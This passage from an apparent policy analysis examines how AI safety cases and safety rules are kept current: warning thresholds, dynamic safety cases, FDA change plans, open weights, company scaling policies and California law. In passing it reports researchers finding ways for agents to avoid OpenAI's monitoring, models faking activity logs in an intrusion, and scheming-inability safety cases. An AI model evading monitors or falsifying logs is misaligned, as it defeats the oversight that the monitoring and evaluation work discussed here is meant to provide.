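Anthropic would reply that its case does not depend on inability alone. If its alignment training and monitoring work as well as it believes, the risk could stay low for longer than METR's reasoning implies. But Anthropic acknowledges in its limitations section that relevant capabilities and behavior might change suddenly with scale, so it is not claiming that the conclusion will last.

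Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Anyone who relied on the earlier rating in the meantime was relying on a false assumption, though the error had nothing to do with a model becoming more capable.

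METR's explanation is the safer basis for deciding when to reassess the risk. If Anthropic is right about its safeguards, reassessing early takes some staff time, but if METR is right, waiting could leave Anthropic using models whose risk is no longer low.

#### The warning threshold for automated research

METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about AI research and development, where the danger is that models could speed up the creation of more powerful models so much that no one could keep them safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but METR thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

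These two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But if Anthropic can't tell whether its models have crossed the threshold, it may lose the time it needs to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated by August, so running them again was unlikely to settle the question.

Outsiders can't settle the question either. For a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is legitimate, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help other companies do the same. But readers who can't see the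 evidence can't tell when it has gone out of date. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the problem is more basic than redaction. She finds companies' safety claims too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and thinks it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI with confidence even for a few months ahead. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can than have them check a company's structured argument.

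Although the science is still immature, a safety case is useful even when nobody can fully verify it, because a developer that writes down its assumptions shows critics which evidence would prove it wrong. For example, a bare claim that the risk is low is hard to test, but if the developer argues that the risk is low because the model can't complete eight specific tasks, that argument fails as soon as the model completes one of them.

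### Should a safety case cover a system's whole life?

Engineers in other industries start a safety case early in a system's development and maintain it until they take the system out of service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI safety researchers for borrowing the term but neglecting most of this process. It argues that AI safety cases mostly justify deploying a finished model, on the grounds that the developer tested it and found no problem.

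They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development. Tests such as firing birds into an engine are only part of the evidence. An equivalent AI safety case would also cover how the developer chose its training data and methods, and whether it considered the risks of a new design before building it. A developer worried about biological weapons, for example, could change what the model learns in training as well as test what it knows afterward.

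They also warn of "paper safety", where people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made. The Nimrod safety case is a good example. BAE and the RAF produced it when the British military already had standards for through-life safety management, so it also shows that a through-life approach doesn't guarantee a good safety case.

The comparison with engines is imperfect because an engineer can often calculate how a change to a turbine blade will affect its strength, but nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's tendency to deceive. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model, however carefully they train it.

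The criticism also fits the early research proposals better than Anthropic's latest report. Feakins and colleagues mainly discuss proposals from 2024 and 2025, including one that limits the safety case to a fixed "deployment window". The August report has sections on whether the training of particular models could have produced hidden misalignment, on monitoring during training, and on the review before a model's first internal use. Covering these topics doesn't make the evidence good, and METR's reviewers had doubts about the report as a whole.

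Evidence about how a model was developed can stay valid longer than the result of a capability test. If a developer never trained a model on data about dangerous pathogens, that remains true of the original model, whereas a model that failed a hacking test can pass it after a tester spends an afternoon building a better scaffold. But leaving out the data protects people only until someone supplies the missing knowledge. Anyone with the weights can do this by fine-tuning the model on that knowledge or connecting it to a search tool that finds it.

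## How can a safety case be kept current after approval?

A developer can keep a safety case current by linking its most important claims to regular measurements and deciding in advance what to do if a measurement gets worse. The nuclear industry and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also have established ways to handle changes after approval, and parts of both would suit frontier AI. These methods help much less once a developer has published a model's weights, because it can't take them back.

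### How a dynamic safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. In December 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a method for making these updates in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a semi-automated revision system that links safety claims to the current state of the AI system.

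The developer first writes the argument in a form that software can check. Each claim points to its evidence and to the model version that the evidence describes. If customers are using version 4 and the tests were run on version 3, the software flags the mismatch, but it can't determine whether the tests were adequate.

The developer then attaches safety performance indicators to the claims. The idea comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), each indicator belongs to one claim and has a threshold, and breaching it indicates that the claim is false. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as attacks traced to the model. Leading indicators, such as the model's score on hacking tests, can change before harm occurs.

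After a breach, the software follows the links from the failed claim to every other claim that depends on it. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't break into a well-defended network, and has used this claim to justify both selling the model to the public and testing it with the safety filters off. The breach reopens both decisions, even if the sales team doesn't know about the testing.

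People then revise the argument. They might add a safeguard, narrow the claim or collect better evidence. Whoever approved the model has to decide again whether its use can continue.

Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, which suggests that developers can put such an argument into the required form. But the demonstration involved no customers or attackers, so it could not show whether the indicators would give enough warning, or whether a company would restrict a profitable product in response to them.

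Later work by Lee and colleagues adds some of the missing parts by providing a pattern for arguing that a system is still acceptably safe after an update. The developer has to show that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version does no worse on safety tests than the old one, and that the indicators are within limits the developer set beforehand. Their case study, of an AI system that assesses bids for government contracts, used a different pattern, so it doesn't test this one.

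According to *CUBICS* (2026), most monitors report whether a system has broken a limit but not how likely a failure has become. A method based on subjective logic instead updates a numerical confidence in each claim in the safety case as measurements arrive. This could reveal a slow decline, but there is little data on rare catastrophes to base the numbers on.

Some narrower AI systems already combine a safety case with a monitor. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) cites SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that detects when its input is unlike its training data. Such a monitor is much less useful for a general-purpose model, which constantly gets unusual requests.

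### A claim about hacking, with its warning value

Suppose a developer sells access to a coding assistant and replaces the underlying model every few months. Its safety case says that the assistant gives amateurs little help with cyberattacks. The numbers are illustrative:

| Part | Entry in the safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant gives an amateur little help in breaking into a company's network |
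| Assumption | A break-in takes an expert at least a week, so a model limited to tasks under 16 hours leaves the amateur most of the hard work |
| Indicator | The model's 50% time horizon on unpublished hacking tasks, with the best public tools and no safety filters |
| Testing | Monthly, and before the release of each new version |
| Warning value | 6 hours |
| Action value | 16 hours |
| Owner | The head of cyber testing |
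| Deadline | 45 days after a warning, to strengthen the safeguards and renew the argument |
| Fallback | Ordinary customers go back to the last version that still tests below 6 hours, and only vetted security professionals keep the new one |

The fallback takes effect if the model reaches the action value or the owner misses the deadline. As with the military's critical intelligence parameters, the developer commits to a response before it knows the measurement.

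The warning value has to be low enough for the developer to finish its response before the indicator reaches the action value. If the response takes *L* days from the moment the indicator crosses the warning value, and the indicator doubles every *D* days, then

warning value = action value ÷ 2^(L/D)

In the example, up to 30 days pass before the next monthly test, the test takes 14 days, and the deadline allows another 45, for a total of 89 days. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the indicator grows 1.6-fold in 89 days, so the warning value can be at most 10 hours. If the test result can also be too low by a factor of 1.5, the maximum falls to 6.7 hours, which the developer rounds down to 6. With a warning value of 15 hours, the indicator could reach 16 hours only 12 days later, before the next monthly test began.

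The formula assumes steady growth. A jump as large as the one from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would take the assistant from 5.9 hours to 14, and at the usual rate it would reach the action value of 16 hours about 25 days later. A 45-day deadline would then be too long, so the deadline should be the date the assistant is forecast to reach the action value, if that comes sooner. The test before each release also matters because a larger jump could skip the warning stage.

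Google DeepMind relies on a similar margin. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the company assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the dangerous level. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what observed behavior would invalidate it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes the developer's response time in its argument. The paper's hypothetical developer keeps looking for holes in its safeguards after launch and forecasts the risk a month ahead. The developer has to fix the problem or restrict access before the risk exceeds the limit. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a developer needs to respond.

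They also allow for safeguards suddenly failing, which could happen if someone publishes a trick that gets past all of them. No indicator would warn of this, so the developer has to show that the risk would stay acceptable for at least a month without effective safeguards. It plausibly would for an attack that takes an amateur many weeks to prepare, but that is much less plausible for a hacking tool that works within hours.

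### Periodic review of the whole case

Indicators cover only what someone thought to measure. Nuclear plants therefore also undergo a review of all important aspects of safety, typically every ten years, as the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends in *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). The operator and regulator can also use the review to decide whether to renew a license or restart a plant after a long shutdown. According to the guide, the review does not replace routine and special reviews.

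An AI developer could use a periodic review, like the one nuclear plants undergo every ten years, to question the safety case from the beginning, including its list of hazards and choice of indicators. Ten years would be far too long between reviews of an AI model, since METR's time horizon would double about 28 times in that period at its recent rate. A nuclear plant that runs for 60 years gets about five reviews. A model that stays on sale for 18 months would need one every three months to get as many.

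That is demanding but possible. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months. The same team could have finished in about three weeks working full time. A review with access to internal evidence might take longer, because this team worked mostly from public documents.

### Approving future changes in advance

In 2024 the FDA took a median of 162 days to authorize an AI medical device, as Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. If every significant update had to go through this process, patients would often get an outdated version. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application.

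FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a plan that describes the planned changes, the methods for developing and checking them, and their likely impact. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all medical devices called for "only a few, specific modifications", according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. The draft also generally excluded major changes to a device's intended use, such as adding a new group of patients, according to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*.

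*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how a developer followed an approved plan to retrain Fibresolve, its AI system that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for correctly identifying patients with and without the disease. The developer tested it on patients whose data had not been used in training, and checked that the new version did no worse than the previous one in any patient subgroup the developer assessed.

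Experience with these plans is still limited. Almarie and colleagues found that only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 had one. The FDA had not authorized any adaptive AI device as of November 2024, according to Healthcare Dive, so the early plans provide little evidence about systems that keep learning by themselves.

Two rules in the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4* would be useful for frontier AI. The first requires a medical device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. Likewise, an AI developer should not be able to get a model with a weak monitor approved by promising to install a better one later.

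The second rule applies when a manufacturer gets a new device cleared by comparing it with an existing one. The manufacturer must use the version of the existing device that the FDA originally authorized, before any changes under the plan. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to compare every update with the original, so that small losses don't accumulate. If each new misuse classifier is compared only with the last and may catch one percentage point fewer attacks, a classifier that starts at 95% can fall to 75% after 20 updates without failing a test.

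The best candidates for advance approval in frontier AI are changes whose effects a developer can specify and test beforehand:

| Change | Suitable for advance approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a misuse classifier on new attacks | Yes | The developer can test it on old attacks, new attacks and harmless requests |
| Sending more of an agent's actions to human reviewers | Yes, if there are enough reviewers | It makes an existing safeguard stricter |
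| Choosing from a fixed list of edits to the agent's scaffold | Yes, if the edits give it no new powers | The regulator can examine the list and the acceptance test |
| Quantizing the model | Sometimes | Its behavior may change, so it has to pass the safety tests again |
| Adding tools or permissions | Usually not | The agent can do new kinds of harm |
| Installing a new base model | No | Nobody knows all its abilities before training |
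| Publishing the weights | No | The developer can't reverse it |

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes a fixed list of permitted edits for agents that assess credit applications. The developer could describe each edit, and the rule for accepting one, in the documents it prepares under the EU AI Act. The paper found no equivalent US template for supervising changes to AI agents. US bank regulators' April 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

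Advance approval also needs a rule for changes that fail. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that the FDA recommends recording such a change but not implementing it, and that neither the FDA nor the EU AI Act explicitly addresses how often an update process produces a bad version. That rate matters when updates are frequent. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its classifiers every 24 hours. If 1% of the new versions are faulty and the acceptance test misses a fifth of those, a faulty version gets through about three times in four years.

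A developer can limit the damage from a faulty update by first trying each update on a small share of traffic and automatically returning to the old version if the results are bad. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends this but warns that strict checks slow down useful updates. It suggests the strictest checks for high-impact tools and looser ones for read-only assistants.

### Objections to dynamic safety cases

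A dynamic safety case could produce more evidence than anyone can review. Lee and colleagues list evidence overload among its main limitations, along with the difficulty of automatically updating the argument when the system's behavior changes. The developer can reduce the amount of evidence by attaching indicators only to assumptions whose failure would undermine the safety argument. With 40 indicators, monthly tests and a 2% false-alarm rate per test, staff would have to investigate about ten false alarms a year. With 400 indicators, they would get nearly two a week and might start to ignore them.

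Tracking fewer indicators makes it easier to miss an unexpected hazard. In the hacking example, attackers might learn to split a break-in into tasks of a few hours each. The assistant could then help with every task while its time horizon stayed at five hours.

DeepMind's safety case had a similar gap. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because that would require awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert. The outside reviewers replied that people have caused enormous damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost at least an estimated $2 billion in the UK alone. Their other main example, a trading error at Knight Capital, cost over $460 million, which is less than the $1 billion they used to define severe harm. Still, the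 CrowdStrike case shows that a model could score low on every stealth test and be dangerous if it can change critical software.

A general monitor for unusual behavior would catch some of these problems, but staff would still have to find the cause. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that when a system's predictions stop matching what happens, the reason could be a changed environment, a broken sensor or an attack. So periodic reviews and incident reports are necessary even with good indicators, though they will still miss some hazards.

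Automation could also turn the safety case into a formality. A system that rewrites the argument after every failed test could make it less accurate while it still looks complete. Lee and colleagues report that language models can draft parts of a safety case but struggle with accuracy and traceable evidence unless a person reviews the work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases.

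The best protection is to let software withdraw a claim but require a person to restore it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes something close to this for AI agents. When a provider releases a new version of an agent's language model, the operator suspends the agent until it passes validation again. Agents in the top two tiers can't get a waiver. A provider's routine update could therefore stop a company's work, so operators would want the right to keep using the old version during revalidation.

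Finally, the developer may be judging its own warnings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer that may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" but explains little about what would make an update necessary. Fixed warning and action values make it harder for a developer to excuse inaction, but it can still get a low score by testing with poor tools, or raise the warning value just before the model reaches it.

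An outside evaluator could make both harder by keeping the test tasks secret, running some of the tests and approving any change to the values. The nuclear industry has a partial precedent, since the IAEA offers outside reviews of periodic safety review programs. Outsiders also need to know which decision depends on the safety case. Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research.

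### Models that nobody can recall

The fallback in the hacking example works because the developer runs the model on its own servers. If the developer publishes the weights, people can keep their copies and remove the safeguards. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* describes work on model safeguards as largely a cat-and-mouse game, in which new attacks appear as soon as new defenses do.

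There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that publishing them is the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, but that it also removes any chance of keeping the model from criminals. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, argues that openness and safety are compatible, but that each release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless standards become much better.

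Before releasing the weights, a developer should therefore show that the model will stay safe for as long as people are likely to use it. If the model reaches the action value at *A* hours, people improve its time horizon by a factor of *g* each year, and they use it for *T* years, its time horizon on release can be at most

release limit = A ÷ g^T

With an action value of 16 hours, three years of use and a doubling every year, the limit is 2 hours. If the test result can be too low by a factor of 1.5, the limit falls to 1.3 hours. With the same test error, it rises to 3.2 hours if people improve the model by only 50% a year. In either case, the released model needs a much larger margin than the hosted assistant, which gets its first warning at 6 hours.

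There is no reliable figure for *g*, and the gains may come early because fine-tuning is inexpensive. The developer should therefore start by testing the most dangerous version it can make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The margin then only has to cover capabilities that others might add later.

The right margin also depends on the type of harm. Planning for three years may be enough for a model that can help someone hack, because defenders keep fixing flaws, but it may not be enough for a model that can help someone make a pathogen.

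A developer might argue that its release adds little risk because similar weights are already public. Even if this is true of each release, the total risk can grow. If each new model is allowed to be 20% more capable than the best public one, the fifth could be about 2.5 times as capable as the model that started the series. Comparing each release with a fixed starting point, as the FDA's rule does for medical devices, would avoid this.

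Clymer and colleagues also mention the argument that open-weight models might offset their danger by making society more resilient, but leave it out of their safety case. The argument is more convincing if defenders get the model first. A developer could offer the model on its own servers for six months, give security teams early access, and publish the weights only if the indicators stay within the release limit. This would let the developer learn from real attacks while it could still withdraw the model.

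After publication, the developer should keep testing the model with new tools. A breach would still be a reason to warn software companies and hold back the next release. But these measures can't restrict the copies people already have, so the developer should work out in advance whom to warn and how they can protect themselves.

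## Who should be able to change a safety rule, and what should force a change?

An agency should be able to tighten an AI safety rule within weeks, but loosening one should take longer and require more evidence. Reviews should happen on set dates, after any serious event, and whenever a model crosses a measured capability threshold, because each trigger misses problems that the others catch. Scheduled reviews are not enough on their own. The US government regularly reviewed its main encryption standard for two decades and reaffirmed it every time, even after a machine costing less than $250,000 broke it.

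### What a review date guarantees

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 to protect unclassified data, and banks soon relied on it too. DES scrambles data with a 56-bit key, so an attacker trying every key would have to test up to 2⁵⁶ of them, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. Its security depended on nobody being able to afford a machine fast enough to do that.

The standard called for a review every five years by the agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

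| Review | Decision | Public evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Reaffirmed | The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day |
| 1988 | Reaffirmed | The National Security Agency wanted to stop endorsing DES |
| 1993 | Reaffirmed | Michael Wiener had published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average |
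| 1999 | Reaffirmed, but single DES only for older systems | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine that found a key in 56 hours |

Bruce Schneier recounts in *Applied Cryptography* (1996) that companies objected to losing DES in the 1988 review because they had no practical alternative. Officials therefore kept the standard, though they had reason to doubt it.

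The reviews did some good. In 1993 NIST warned that it would consider stronger alternatives to DES at the next review, and it began looking for a successor in January 1997, months before anyone publicly broke a DES-encrypted message. But NIST didn't approve the successor until November 2001, and it didn't withdraw DES until May 2005, almost seven years after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's demonstration.

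A review date therefore guarantees, at best, that someone makes a decision. It doesn't ensure that a replacement is ready or that the evidence affects the outcome. NIST could have committed in advance to withdrawing DES once a $1 million machine could find a key in a day. Wiener's design would have met that condition in 1993, though officials might have objected that nobody had built the machine.

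NIST now also uses end dates. Its draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024) covers the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic but that a large quantum computer could break. It proposes discouraging the weaker versions after 2030 and forbidding all of them after 2035. Unlike a review date, an end date retires the old standard unless someone acts to keep it, which gives its users a reason to start replacing it early.

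The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for whether an end date is early enough. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the old method takes *y* years, and a suitable quantum computer is *z* years away, there is a problem when

x + y > z

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, the replacement takes 8, and the computer arrives in 15. Anyone who copied records sent during the last three years of the replacement could read them while they were still supposed to be secret.

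NIST published replacement standards in August 2024, before it proposed the end dates. AI regulators don't have that advantage. If a regulator sets an end date for a monitoring method and nobody has a better method by then, it has to extend the date or stop companies from using the models that depend on the old one.

### Events and measurements as triggers

An event can start a review at any time. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face led to a legislative hearing within three weeks of OpenAI's disclosure and a governor's order in September that gave a working group two months to propose changes. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add model containment rules to a federal bill after the incident.

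But an event trigger works only after something has gone wrong, and it depends on how an event is defined. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described a July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 that would have required developers to report any model that deceived them to get around their monitoring, except in a test designed to elicit this. The enacted version added a condition of increased catastrophic risk. Without it, the faked activity logs in the July intrusion would probably have been reportable if the models were above the compute threshold.

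A capability measurement can trigger a review before anyone is harmed, as the safety performance indicators in a dynamic safety case are meant to do. But whoever does the measuring may not want to find that a capability has reached the level that triggers a review. Anthropic has described this problem itself, as Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), reaching a higher capability threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

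| Trigger | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Nobody has to notice a problem first | The assumption fails between reviews, or the reviewers change nothing |
| Event | It shows that the danger is real | The harm has already happened, or the definition excludes it |
| Measured capability | It can give early warning | The test is too easy, or the tester has a reason to find nothing |

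The triggers fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. For instance, a yearly review could catch a badly chosen capability test that would never start a review by itself.

### How companies change their own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each began with a trigger based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become ten times as efficient, which are Epoch AI's central estimates, effective compute grows fiftyfold. The three triggers would then work as follows:

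| | Anthropic (2023) | OpenAI (2023) | Google DeepMind (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute that calls for new tests | 4× | More than 2× | 6× |
| Time to reach it at 50× a year | About 4 months | About 2 months | About 5½ months |
| Other trigger | Every 3 months | A major algorithmic breakthrough | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

All three companies later relied more on judgment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 calls for regular testing and early-warning thresholds but no longer gives a compute multiple. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve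 the tests.

That reason is fair, since a rushed test can wrongly suggest that a model is safe. But with a fixed multiple, an outsider who knows the compute can tell whether a test is overdue, while nobody outside the company can easily judge whether it should have considered a threshold "plausible".

Anthropic revises its policy much more often than it used to. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first revision came almost 13 months after the original. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and four more versions followed in the next 134 days. The last, from 8 July, was still current in early December, according to Anthropic's list of versions.

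Version 3.0 made the largest changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was described in its own text as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this language. It also moved protecting model weights from theft by the most capable states out of the company's own commitments and into its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's main reason is that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace of AI development.

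Some changes were improvements. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months that covers internal models posing significant extra risk. It must also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are clearly more effective and cost about the same. Williams and Freund first disliked the update but came to view it more favorably, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

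They are probably right that an honest plan is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep. But the episode shows that a voluntary commitment can guarantee little. Earlier, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders its stronger security standard had to stop, eight days before it put that standard into effect.

OpenAI's 2025 revision was also mixed. It requires a report on whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it no longer treats persuasion as a main risk category, and it lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision mostly widened its framework, adding harmful manipulation and extending safety reviews to some internal uses.

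Frequent changes make it harder to compare one assessment with the next. Between its previous risk report and the one in August 2026, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, as well as its rules on redaction and review. A different conclusion in the later report could therefore reflect changes in the models, the thresholds or both. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by also reporting each result against the previous threshold for at least one more cycle.

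Goals can also have deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its misuse classifiers. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the findings of outside participants in its bug bounty program. The test was concrete, but Anthropic set the goal and judged the result.

A company may also apply its own policy at an awkward time. Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of the RSP shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* report.

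### What the law adds to company policies

SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis. A developer can therefore weaken its framework, as long as it explains why. The framework must also cover how the developer updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update.

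Even this rule may not apply to the best-known policies. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents, which may require less than the policy does.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers sign and use to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. A signatory has to assess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework is no longer adequate. It also has to define trigger points for lighter tests, and can base these points on time, training compute, new tools or wider access.

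Each model also has its own report, which the signatory must update when it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. For its most capable models, the signatory must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the risk has not materially changed. Together, these requirements cover all three triggers, because serious incidents can also undermine the justification. The weakness is that the developer is usually the first to judge whether anything material has changed.

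### What can outside evaluators see and publish?

Outside evaluators can make it harder for a developer to overlook a trigger for changing a safety rule. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

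OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will each work inside the company within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both arrangements improve on reviews that a company could veto, but the powers companies keep still matter, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study of AI research showed. Delays are a separate problem because the evidence goes out of date. At the recent rate, the time horizon of the best models grows by more than a third in 60 days. An agreed scope could also prevent an evaluator from following up a problem it finds by accident.

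Outside researchers with access to a developer's systems can find faults that the developer has missed. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

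But these evaluators have no power to start a formal review or stop a model. Anthropic has proposed that California give their findings legal weight. According to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if there was a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. Companies would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying their auditors directly. OpenAI supported auditors inside companies but not court orders to block risky models.

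The fund is a good idea because an auditor that depends on one client's fees may hesitate to displease that client. A court would also protect the developer from an unfounded accusation. However, a judge would need evidence quickly, in a form a non-specialist could assess.

### Who may change the law in California?

California has considered several answers to this question since 2024:

| Law or proposal | Who would change the rule | How often |
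|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | A new Frontier Model Division | Yearly, from 2027 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | The attorney general | Yearly, from 2027 |
| SB 53, as enacted | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Advice yearly, changes at any time |
| Ballot measure proposed for 2026 | A new AI Safety Commission | Yearly decisions on which companies to regulate |
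| Keeping Human Control of AI Act, December 2026 | The Office of Emergency Services | Quarterly |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed a version of SB 1047 that let the new division update the compute threshold by regulation. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* records another version that gave that power to the Government Operations Agency. Under the June 2024 draft, the law would have covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded the compute threshold and its computing power cost more than $100 million. Only the legislature could change the dollar figure.

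The cost condition would have made the power to lower the threshold much less useful. On chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, $100 million pays for about 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The division could have lowered the threshold from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁵, but models trained with less than 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still have cost too little to qualify. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have excluded larger and larger training runs.

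The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had a similar restriction. The attorney general could redefine a "large developer" every year, and the old definition would stay in force until a new one replaced it. But adding less wealthy developers, or those far behind the frontier, would take a new law, which the attorney general could only propose to the legislature, even if those developers became dangerous.

Legislators removed even this limited power in September 2025, when they narrowed the bill. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

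There is also a principled argument for the change, since the attorney general enforces SB 53 and an official who brings cases under a law arguably should not decide which companies it covers. But that argument would support giving the power to another agency, and the legislature kept the power itself.

California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. The department must also follow a federal definition where this is consistent with the act's purposes. It agreed to review only public comments received before 1 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Those comments will not reflect the intrusion, though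 the department can still consider it.

If the legislature passes an ordinary bill in 2027, the change will normally take effect on 1 January 2028. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen tenfold in the year since the recommendations. An urgent bill can take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

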